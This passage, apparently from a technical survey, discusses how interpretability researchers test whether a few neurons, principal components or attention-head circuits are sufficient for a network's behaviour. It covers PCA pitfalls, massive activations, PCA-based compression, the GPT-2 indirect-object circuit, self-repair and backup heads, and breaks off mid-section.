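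That last result has at least two explanations. The model may have computed the fact earlier, so that these neurons respond to it without contributing to the answer. Or other neurons may take over when one is missing, as in the OR network. We can't distinguish these explanations by removing a single neuron.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. A final component, the direction head, computes the neutrino's direction from this vector alone.

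An SAE trained on the vectors learned features that tracked the quality of the detector signal, the brightness of the event and the detector's geometry. Removing or overwriting these features, singly or in groups, left the predicted direction almost unchanged, whereas replacing the entire vector with its average changed the direction by 56° on average. Replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction changed the direction by only 0.65°, so the SAE was not simply too inaccurate to reveal an effect.

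Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same vectors to predict how far off the direction would be. This head did depend on the features for quality and brightness. Whether a network "uses" information therefore depends on which later part of it we examine, but a probe on the shared vector gives the same result for both heads.

### What a small $k$ supports

When a sparse probe scores well at small $k$ and passes the controls, a few units carry enough information to predict the property on texts like those in the test. As with circuits, the number of units found is only an upper limit on the number needed. The probe may also leave out other units that carry the same information, because it gains little from a second neuron that duplicates the first.

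This shows that the neurons are sufficient for the probe, not that they are sufficient for the model. Gurnee and colleagues probed for properties of the input, and the model's prediction usually depends on many such properties. For example, a neuron that perfectly identifies French can't determine the next French word by itself. Even when the property is what the model has to output, later layers may get it from other parts of the network.

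Suppose a network has to output the sign of $y$, which is equally often $+1$ and $-1$. One neuron, $a_1$, equals $y$ exactly. Each of the neurons $a_2, \dots, a_{101}$ equals $0.3y$ plus its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The network outputs the sign of

$$a_2 + a_3 + \cdots + a_{101}$$

In this sum, the signal is $30y$ and the noise has a standard deviation of only 10, so the output is nearly always right.

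| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on $a_1$ | 100% |
| Probe on any one of the other neurons | 62% |
| Intact network | 99.9% |
| Network with $a_1$ set to zero | 99.9% |
| Network with only $a_1$ kept and the rest set to zero | 50% |

A sparse probe would select $a_1$, correctly showing that one neuron is enough to predict $y$. But the network's output doesn't depend on $a_1$. It depends on a hundred other neurons, each of which predicts $y$ barely better than guessing. If we keep only $a_1$, the sum is 0 for every input, so the output no longer depends on $y$, even though $a_1$ still equals $y$.

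## Projecting activations onto principal components

To test whether a few directions are enough for the network itself, which probes cannot show, an experimenter can erase all other directions at some layer and let the later layers compute an output from what remains. Experimenters usually choose the directions to keep with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them.

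For a layer with $d$ neurons, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on many inputs, record the layer's activation $x$ for each, and subtract the average activation $\mu$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these centred activations. Its eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are the principal components, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$. Sort them from the largest variance to the smallest.
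3. Choose a number $k$ and replace each activation with its projection onto the first $k$ principal components:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(v_i^\top (x - \mu)\big)\, v_i$$

4. Run the rest of the network on $\hat{x}$ and compare its output with the original output.

Projecting activations onto principal components is a keep-only test with mean ablation, since every discarded direction takes its average value. But it keeps directions rather than parts of the network. A principal component usually mixes all the neurons in a layer, so a network that still works when only 16 principal components are kept may need every neuron to compute them.

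### Variance kept and behaviour kept

Among all sets of $k$ perpendicular directions, the first $k$ principal components give the smallest average squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Researchers often choose $k$ so that the share of variance kept,

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \cdots + \lambda_d},$$

reaches 90% or 95%. This measures how well the projection reconstructs the activation, which can be very different from how well it preserves the output.

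Suppose a layer's activations have two principal components with variances 99 and 1, and the output depends only on the second. Projecting onto the first component keeps 99% of the variance but makes the network give the same output for every input. The second component alone preserves all of the network's behaviour, even though it accounts for 1% of the variance.

If the rest of the network is a single weighted sum $w^\top x$, we can calculate the loss exactly. Dropping the direction $v_i$ removes

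$$\lambda_i\,(w^\top v_i)^2$$

from the variance of the output. PCA uses only the first factor, $\lambda_i$. If the weights on the two directions in the example were 1 and 10, they would contribute 99 and 100 to the output's variance, so the direction with 1% of the activation variance would account for half of the output's.

Variance also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Dividing a ReLU neuron's activation by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change what the network computes, but it reduces that neuron's variance by a factor of 10,000. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different principal components.

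### Image classifiers

Some of the best results come from the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained three networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and projected the activations that feed the final readout. ResNet-18 needed 16 principal components to keep 95% of the variance, ResNet-34 needed 14 and DenseNet-121 needed 15. With these, each network's accuracy stayed within 0.06 percentage points of its original value, which was between 86% and 88%. For ResNet-18, whose last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, Yadav also tried other cut-offs:

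| Principal components kept | Variance threshold | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 16 | 95% | −0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | −3.02 |
| 7 | 70% | −5.18 |

Yadav concludes that most of the dimensions are noise, but the network's design guarantees that most of them can be removed without changing the output, even before training. The readout computes ten logits, $Wx + b$, where $W$ has ten rows. A change to $x$ that is perpendicular to all ten rows leaves every logit the same, so at most ten directions can affect the logits. At most nine can affect the differences between logits, which determine the predicted class.

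The experiment shows that the high-variance directions are close to the ones the readout uses. Accuracy holds with nine principal components and drops with eight. The variance per component also drops after the ninth component. The eighth and ninth seem to add about a tenth of the variance each, while the next six together add less than a twentieth. *Neural collapse* would explain this. Late in training, a classifier's activations tend to cluster around their class averages, and ten class averages span at most nine dimensions after centring.

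The number of classes sets no such limit before the last hidden layer, because nonlinear layers still follow. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) studied a ResNet-18 that has eight blocks and reaches 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They projected each block's output onto its first principal components and trained three kinds of classifier on these projections. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy, or about 83%. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed to reach this level held only 20% to 40% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 90% of the variance would keep far more components than necessary.

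However, Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers instead of running the rest of the network, so these are probing results. They also rescaled every neuron to have the same variance before applying PCA, which changes both the principal components and the share of variance each one explains.

In the earlier blocks, a nearest-neighbour classifier did best with about 100 principal components and got worse with more. A support vector machine with flat class boundaries kept improving as components were added, up to the whole space. The low-variance directions therefore contained information about the class, but only the support vector machine benefited from it.

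Counting the principal components needed to explain some share of the variance is weaker evidence still. *NISP* (2017), a paper on removing neurons from networks, used such counts to guide how many neurons to keep. Explaining 95% of the variance in the last hidden layer took 120 of 500 principal components in LeNet and 2,234 of 4,096 in AlexNet, two early image networks. The standard versions of these networks have 10 and 1,000 classes, so their readouts can use at most 10 and 1,000 directions, provided the activations were recorded after the layer's nonlinearity. The variance count therefore overstates the number of directions LeNet needs by at least a factor of 12.

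According to Harley and colleagues, Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance changes across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. A low count may therefore reflect the architecture and the images more than what the network has learned.

Yadav measured the *effective dimension* of ResNet-18's last hidden layer before and after adding random noise. Effective dimension is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals $d$ if all $d$ directions have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because most of the noise was in directions the readout can't use.

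In DenseNet-121, noise of the same strength lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Yadav attributes this drop to the network's many skip connections, which would spread the disturbance, but the noise entered after all of them. The cause may instead be that DenseNet-121's activations are smaller, so the same noise obscures more of the signal.

Removing the top principal components, instead of keeping them, tests whether they are necessary. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) ran this test on networks that had and had not been made to memorise labels, using random directions as a control. In the networks that had not been made to memorise, removing random directions did little harm, but removing the top principal components did severe damage.

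### Networks with a known structure

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, applied the full procedure to a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds them together. Its inputs are the numbers of protons and neutrons and the property to predict, and the data covers 3,363 nuclei. They projected the input embeddings or a hidden layer onto the first $k$ principal components, set the rest to zero, and ran the remaining layers. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy in predicting binding energy.

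Kitouni and colleagues ran this test partly because PCA can create misleading patterns. When data varies smoothly or contains noise, its principal components can look like waves even if the data has no oscillations. The embeddings of successive proton numbers formed a spiral in the first three principal components, so the researchers needed evidence that the network used these directions.

Some principal components of the last hidden layer also resembled terms from nuclear theory. The first resembled the largest term in the standard formula for binding energy, a term that grows with the total number of protons and neutrons. The fifth resembled a correction for "magic numbers", at which nuclei are unusually stable. The seventh, which varied on a much smaller scale, resembled a term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. Keeping only the first four components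 would have preserved the general trend but lost the magic-number and even-odd effects, which are both real.

The network predicts each property as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so a single direction in that layer, given by the weights, is enough to predict binding energy. PCA needs several directions because it finds them without using the weights.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated training data for which they could calculate the number of dimensions a transformer needs. Five hidden random processes ran in parallel, and each combination of their outputs became one token. To predict the next token, a transformer needs to track the likely state of every process. Tracking the processes separately takes two dimensions each, or $5 \times 2 = 10$ in total, while representing every combination of states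 would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

Capturing 95% of the variance in the activations should take 10 dimensions if the model tracks the processes separately and 135 if it represents them jointly. The trained transformer took 11, down from about 100 before training. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

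Linear regression recovered the state of all five processes from the activations, and according to the theory, this information is enough for optimal prediction. Together with the variance count, this is stronger evidence of sufficiency than the count alone. It isn't a direct test, though, because the model wasn't run on the projected activations.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately loses information. The models still first learned a representation with about 10 dimensions. When there was enough noise, this representation later expanded, which improved the models' predictions. The early representation was therefore good but not fully sufficient.

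### Making networks smaller with PCA

If a network works on a projection, its weight matrices can be smaller. Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, begin with a change of coordinates that has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer computes $hW + b$ from an activation $h$, written as a row, and let the columns of $V$ be the principal components. Then

$$hW + b = \big[(h-\mu)V\big]\big[V^\top W\big] + \big(b + \mu W\big)$$

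because $VV^\top$ is the identity matrix. The first bracket contains the activation's coordinates along the principal components, from the highest variance to the lowest. Deleting the last columns of $V$ shortens these coordinates and removes the matching rows of the new weight matrix $V^\top W$.

Waleffe and Rekatsinas trained wide networks for a few epochs (passes through the data), shrank them in this way, also removed some output neurons, and continued training.

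| Dataset | Network | Parameters before | Parameters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Conv4 | 2.4 million | 0.1 million | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-20 | 4.3 million | 1.3 million | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 143.7 million | 27.2 million | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 98.0 million | 62.4 million | 77.5% | 77.6% |

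The accuracy before the cut is that of the full-sized network after ordinary training. Because the smaller networks had further training, the results show that networks of this size can learn the tasks, but they don't show that the original networks would have worked after the cut without it.

Waleffe and Rekatsinas also tracked an 8,192-dimensional layer of Conv4 during training. After two epochs, about 50 directions had a variance above 0.1, and the network had reached 93% of its best test accuracy. By the fifth epoch, when test accuracy peaked, there were about 200. The number kept rising quickly after that, but the network improved only on its training images, so high-variance directions can also come from overfitting.

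*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) introduced a similar method for language models. Between layers, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so one can rotate the residual stream, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the output. SliceGPT uses PCA on sample text to choose a rotation that orders the coordinates from high variance to low, then removes the last coordinates and their rows and columns in the weight matrices. Each layer has its own rotation, so the method adds small matrices to convert between them, which offsets some of the savings.

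SliceGPT removed up to 25% of the parameters in language models. Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their average score on a set of standard tasks, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. These cuts are far smaller than the one in ResNet-18, where 16 of 512 dimensions were enough. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens, usually more than the number of dimensions in its residual stream, so the number of outputs doesn't guarantee that any dimension can be removed.

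Later compression methods use these ideas differently. QuaRot (2024), also by Ashkboos and colleagues, uses rotations to spread unusually large activations over many coordinates, so that each number can be stored in four bits. It deletes nothing. MoDeGPT (2024) shrinks groups of matrices together and chooses what to remove by how well the group's output is preserved. This is closer to measuring behaviour than ranking directions by input variance is.

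### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Early MLP layers produce these *massive activations* in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. Attention heads tend to put much of their attention on these tokens, which are then called *attention sinks*.

A massive activation can dominate PCA even if it is rare. If a direction has the value $M$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and 0 on the others, its variance is

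$$p(1-p)M^2$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ on one token in 100, the variance is 9,900. If the model's other 767 directions each have a variance of 1, this direction accounts for 93% of the total variance, although it only separates 1% of tokens from the other 99%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the language models they studied. It accounted for more than 95% in five of them, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In those five, a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would keep one direction out of hundreds or thousands and discard nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary word from another.

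Even much higher percentages can be misleading. Let $w_1$ be the first principal component's share of the variance. If a reconstruction gets that direction right, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is larger than the unexplained share of the total by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

With $w_1 = 0.999$, this is a factor of 1,000. Delisle and Tan used sparse autoencoders, but the same arithmetic applies to PCA. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left unexplained 33% of the variance outside the first principal component.

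Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. It reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93% to 94% in an early and a middle layer and 11% in the last. The problem also occurs in vision transformers. The first principal component explained 96% of the variance in DINOv2-base, and adding *registers*, extra tokens that can hold the large values, reduced this to about 4%.

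The model's attention sinks depend on the dominant direction, so an experiment can't simply discard it. Delisle and Tan set it aside, trained their autoencoder on the rest, and added it back before running the later layers. A PCA experiment could do the same by always keeping the first principal component and reporting the share of the remaining variance that the other retained components explain.

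### Information in low-variance directions

Even without massive activations, some kinds of information may account for more variance than others. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) by training networks to output several unrelated properties of the same input. Some properties were easy to compute, such as one directly present in the input, while others required combining several parts of it, as XOR does. The networks learned to output both kinds accurately, but the easy properties accounted for much more of the variance in their activations.

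Projecting such a network's activations onto their first few principal components may therefore preserve the answers that are easy to compute but lose the harder ones. This is a serious problem for interpretability, because researchers often want to understand the hard computation.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found a direction for each of 27 simple concepts, such as male versus female and country versus capital, from the difference in language model activations between paired words. They ranked all directions by a kind of variance and measured how far down the ranking they had to go to recover half of a concept's direction (by squared length). On average over 17 models, they had to go past directions accounting for 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for a random direction.

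The concepts ranked lower than random directions in 14 models, level with them in one, and higher in two. Subtracting paired words may also cancel high-variance information they share. Acharya and colleagues checked this in a few models using directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, and these directions also tended towards the low-variance end.

But the variance here is that of the unembedding matrix, not the activations. This matrix converts the final residual stream into logits and has one row for each token. Moving the residual stream along a low-variance direction of the matrix changes the logits little. The study therefore doesn't show that PCA on activations would lose these concepts, and Acharya and colleagues note that activations may have a different structure.

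Their probing results are more relevant to sufficiency. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from only the top 10% or only the bottom 10% of directions in the same ranking. In six of eight models, probes using the top directions did better by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Neither subset was sufficient for the probe, since both kinds of probe scored between 51% and 64% across all eight models, while probes using every direction scored between 78% and 86%.

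They also added concept directions to the activations of five models to see whether this disrupted the models' predictions of ordinary text. In three of the models, adding the high-variance part of a direction did more damage than adding the low-variance part. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the high-variance part raised *perplexity* (a measure of prediction error) by 4.8% at one strength, while the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. The other two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, didn't show this pattern. A smaller disturbance isn't evidence that a direction is unimportant, because these experiments added information rather than removing it.

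Low-variance directions can also be dispensable. Sharma and colleagues (2023) improved a language model's reasoning by removing the weakest components of some weight matrices. Acharya and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, but it seems to conflict with them, since removing those components did no harm.

A principal component also may not match any single property of the input, even if the top components together contain the right information. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tested this on 28 artificial image filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. Judging by pictures generated along each component, they found frequency and phase but not angle, with either three or six components. They found all three properties with independent component analysis, which doesn't require the directions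 to be perpendicular. PCA may have missed angle because of this requirement, which Barez and colleagues also list among PCA's main limitations, since the features in a network often overlap.

### Inputs unlike those used for PCA

PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them on a particular collection of inputs, so it can discard a direction that matters on other inputs. Suppose the activation along a direction is 10 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.01, so PCA will probably discard it. If the network needs this direction only when it is active, discarding it changes at most 0.01% of answers on ordinary data, but could change every answer on a test made up entirely of the rare inputs.

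Friedman and colleagues found such gaps in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on computer code and on sequences of nested brackets, where the model must predict which kind of bracket to close next. They then simplified the vectors that attention heads compare when selecting which tokens to take information from. One method projected these vectors onto a few directions, much as PCA does, and another grouped them into clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's centre.

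On new examples similar to the training data, the simplified models closely matched the originals. They matched less well on examples with a different structure, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training. In some cases the simplified model failed where the original succeeded, and in others it did better than the original. The second result is also a failure of explanation, because someone who studied the simplified model would wrongly expect the original to succeed.

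Holding out part of the same dataset can't detect this problem, because the rare cases are just as rare in the held-out part. An experimenter has to choose test inputs that differ in a relevant way, which requires some idea of what the network might be doing.

### When projection is a sound test of sufficiency

Projection directly tests sufficiency if the experimenter runs the network's original later layers on the projected activations, without retraining them, and compares the outputs with those from the full activations. Yadav did this, as did Kitouni and colleagues. Counting the components needed to explain a given share of the variance doesn't involve the later layers, and training a new classifier or training the network further replaces them.

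The projection also has to cover every route to the output. In a transformer, projecting the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token position, limits all later computation to the kept directions. Projecting the output of a single attention head or MLP is not enough, because later layers still receive information from the rest of the residual stream. If 16 directions are enough at each of two layers tested separately, they may not be enough when both are projected at once, because the errors can add up.

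Accuracy, like an average recovery score, can hide changes that offset each other. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a drop of 0.05 percentage points is a net loss of five correct answers, but the projection could have turned 105 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right. Comparing probabilities image by image would reveal these changes, along with any too small to affect the predicted class.

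Two controls help interpret a success. Projecting onto $k$ random directions shows whether the principal components matter or almost any $k$ directions would work. Repeating the experiment on an untrained copy of the network, as with probes, shows how low-dimensional the activations are before training. In a last hidden layer, comparing $k$ with the number of directions the readout can use also helps.

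If the projected network still behaves like the original, the kept directions are sufficient on the inputs tested, whatever their share of the variance. If it doesn't, a different set of $k$ directions might still be sufficient. In the example with variances of 99 and 1, the second direction is enough on its own, but PCA keeps it only after the first, so the PCA set has to include both. Finding smaller sets requires choosing directions by their effect on the output, for instance by learning a mask over them.

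## Circuits worked out by hand in language models

Some researchers trace a circuit by hand, working out what each component does before testing whether the components are sufficient together. Variance rankings and probes, by contrast, select a small set by formula without determining what its members do. The best-known circuit traced by hand is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. To check it, they introduced the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and much later circuit research uses some version of these.

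### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called *indirect object identification*. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

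Three steps are enough to do the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads in the model carry out these steps. Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
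| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal, using what the previous-token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend from the last word to "Mary" and raise its score |
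| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Attend in the same way but lower the score |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, or 18%. The paper gives its size as 1.1% of the model because it counts each head separately at every token position.

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they call *path patching*. It measures how strongly one head affects a chosen receiver, such as the final logits or another head, without passing through any other head on the way:

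1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the head set to its activation from the copy and every other head frozen at its original activation. Save the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it respond normally. The change in the logit difference is the effect of that path.

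With the final logits as the receiver, three heads stood out for raising the logit difference and two for lowering it. The three that raised it attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then used these name movers as the receivers in the next round, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back to the early layers in the same way.

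The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for *which* name is the repeated one and one for *where* it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were wrong. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is right, random or reversed. With both signals reversed, the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This is much more specific than a sufficiency score, because it predicts what happens when the circuit gets wrong information as well as when it gets none.

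### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the heads together by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Averaging over the original sentences would have made the test too easy, because they all repeat a name and the average would still have carried information about the repeat, which the circuit is supposed to detect itself. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

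The test of the 26-head circuit left the model's MLPs intact. Ablating every MLP except the first layer's makes the model's logit difference negative, at −1.1, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with the MLPs.

For *faithfulness*, they compared the average logit difference $F$ of the model $M$ and the circuit $C$:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

This shortfall is 13% of 3.56, which leaves the circuit with 87% of the model's performance.

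Wang and colleagues tested *completeness* by removing the same heads $K$ from the circuit and the model and measuring the gap between the two logit differences. The gap was small when $K$ was a random subset of the circuit or one whole class of heads. But when they built $K$ greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. One of the sets they found greedily contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures don't suggest which mechanism is missing, and the paper leaves that question open.

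For *minimality*, they looked for a set $K$ of other heads that makes each head $v$ in the circuit matter. The score is

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

which is the effect of removing $v$ once $K$ has gone. (The main text of the paper misprints this formula.) Take one of the four S-inhibition heads. With the other three removed, the circuit's logit difference was 1.01, and removing this head as well lowered it to 0.24. Its score is therefore 0.77, or 22% of 3.56. Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%.

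That is a low bar. Removing either of the two weakest backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all the name movers and negative heads had been removed. The researchers could also choose, for each head, the $K$ that made its effect largest. Because the criterion uses the absolute value of the change, a head passes even if the circuit does better without it. For example, with two name movers already removed, removing the third raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that the third belongs in the circuit.

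Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a naive one that leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The naive circuit has only 13 heads, by the paper's list, but it matched the full model more closely than the 26-head circuit did, with a faithfulness shortfall of 0.1. The omissions probably offset each other, since some of the missing heads raise the correct name's score and others lower it.

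The two circuits differ in completeness. When $K$ is the three name movers, the full model still works because it has backup heads, but the naive circuit has no heads left to copy the name, so the gap is large. Random subsets also showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. However, the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so the extra 13 heads brought no clear improvement on the hardest test.

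### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the ablated model and kept the eight strongest heads that weren't already in another class, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and two favour the repeated name. The negative heads also lowered the right name's score less than before the ablation, and one now raised it.

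Researchers use the term *self-repair* when later parts of a model compensate for an ablated part in this way. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to learn backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer still caused another to compensate in language models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

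*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, extended the study of self-repair from one task to ordinary text. It ablated each attention head and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the drop expected from losing the head's direct contribution. Self-repair shows up as a smaller drop than expected, because something in the model has compensated for the loss. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model sizes and families, but it was only partial.

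Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed this effect, although no attention head or MLP comes after them. The obvious candidate explanation is the normalization step before the logits, which rescales the final vector to a standard length. If removing a head shortens that vector by 10%, everything left in it has about 11% more effect on the logits.

Normalization can't explain most of the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small, though. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured these heads again using their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57. This is good evidence that the backup heads compensate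 for part of the loss. When Gong and colleagues also froze the normalization, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

Their main contribution is a way to find backup heads without knowing them in advance. They ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much more damage the second ablation does. This ranking separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best tested method that uses only the intact model. When the name movers were removed, the gap between the documented circuit's response and the full model's was 0.30. The gap was 0.24 for a circuit made of the primary heads and the top eight heads from the new ranking.

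The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested twelve further cases, with several kinds of heads, and the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, heads chosen this way completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did. The chosen heads outperformed the next-strongest heads known to do the same job, a tougher comparison, in only five of the eight.

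"Backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure and then switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons step by step. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal signal, −1 is the signal from a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution to the right verdict then followed a straight line,

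$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose a component has $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. In the intact model it contributes $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it works against the right answer. If an ablation moves the dose to 0, its contribution becomes $+1$. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change looks like a rescue. Ahmad and colleagues call such components *counterweights*. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the indirect-object task fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

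This account fits what the others saw. The backup heads in GPT-2 small already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and the negative heads had a weaker effect once the name movers were removed. It also explains why the amount of repair depends on the replacement value, since zero, average and resampled activations correspond to different doses. But the larger models were tested on only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They checked the line at doses within the range they had fitted, so, as they acknowledge, another smooth curve might fit as well.

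Both accounts imply the same problem for tests of necessity, because removing a component understates its role whether a backup component becomes active or an opposing component becomes weaker.

### A circuit for learning from examples in the prompt

Gao and Gao traced a circuit in three models of three to four billion parameters, over twenty times the size of GPT-2 small. The models' task is to label a new sentence after seeing labelled examples, such as pleasant sentences followed by "foo" and unpleasant ones followed by "bar".

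In Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, the labels in the prompt work as a lookup table. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, two heads supply the class of the new sentence. About ninety later heads, the *readers*, then attend to the labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy those labels. If no label has occurred twice, the readers mostly attend to the first token of the prompt instead, and the model favours no label.

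Swapping experiments support this picture. An attention head uses *keys* to select which positions to attend to and *values* for what it copies from them. Gao and Gao looked at the eight readers with the sharpest attention. Exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt lowered the right label's margin over the wrong one by 2.16 nats through these readers' values at the label tokens, and raised it by 0.56 through the keys. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 0.55 nats through the keys and raised it by 0.10 through the values. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

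For the keep-only test, they kept 67 heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the final position, where the answer appears. All earlier positions ran normally, so the model still built its lookup table, and the test measures only whether the 67 heads can read it. The evidence for how the model builds the table comes from the swaps.

The result depended almost entirely on the replacement value. The table shows the margin for rare-word labels such as "quil" and placeholder labels such as "foo".

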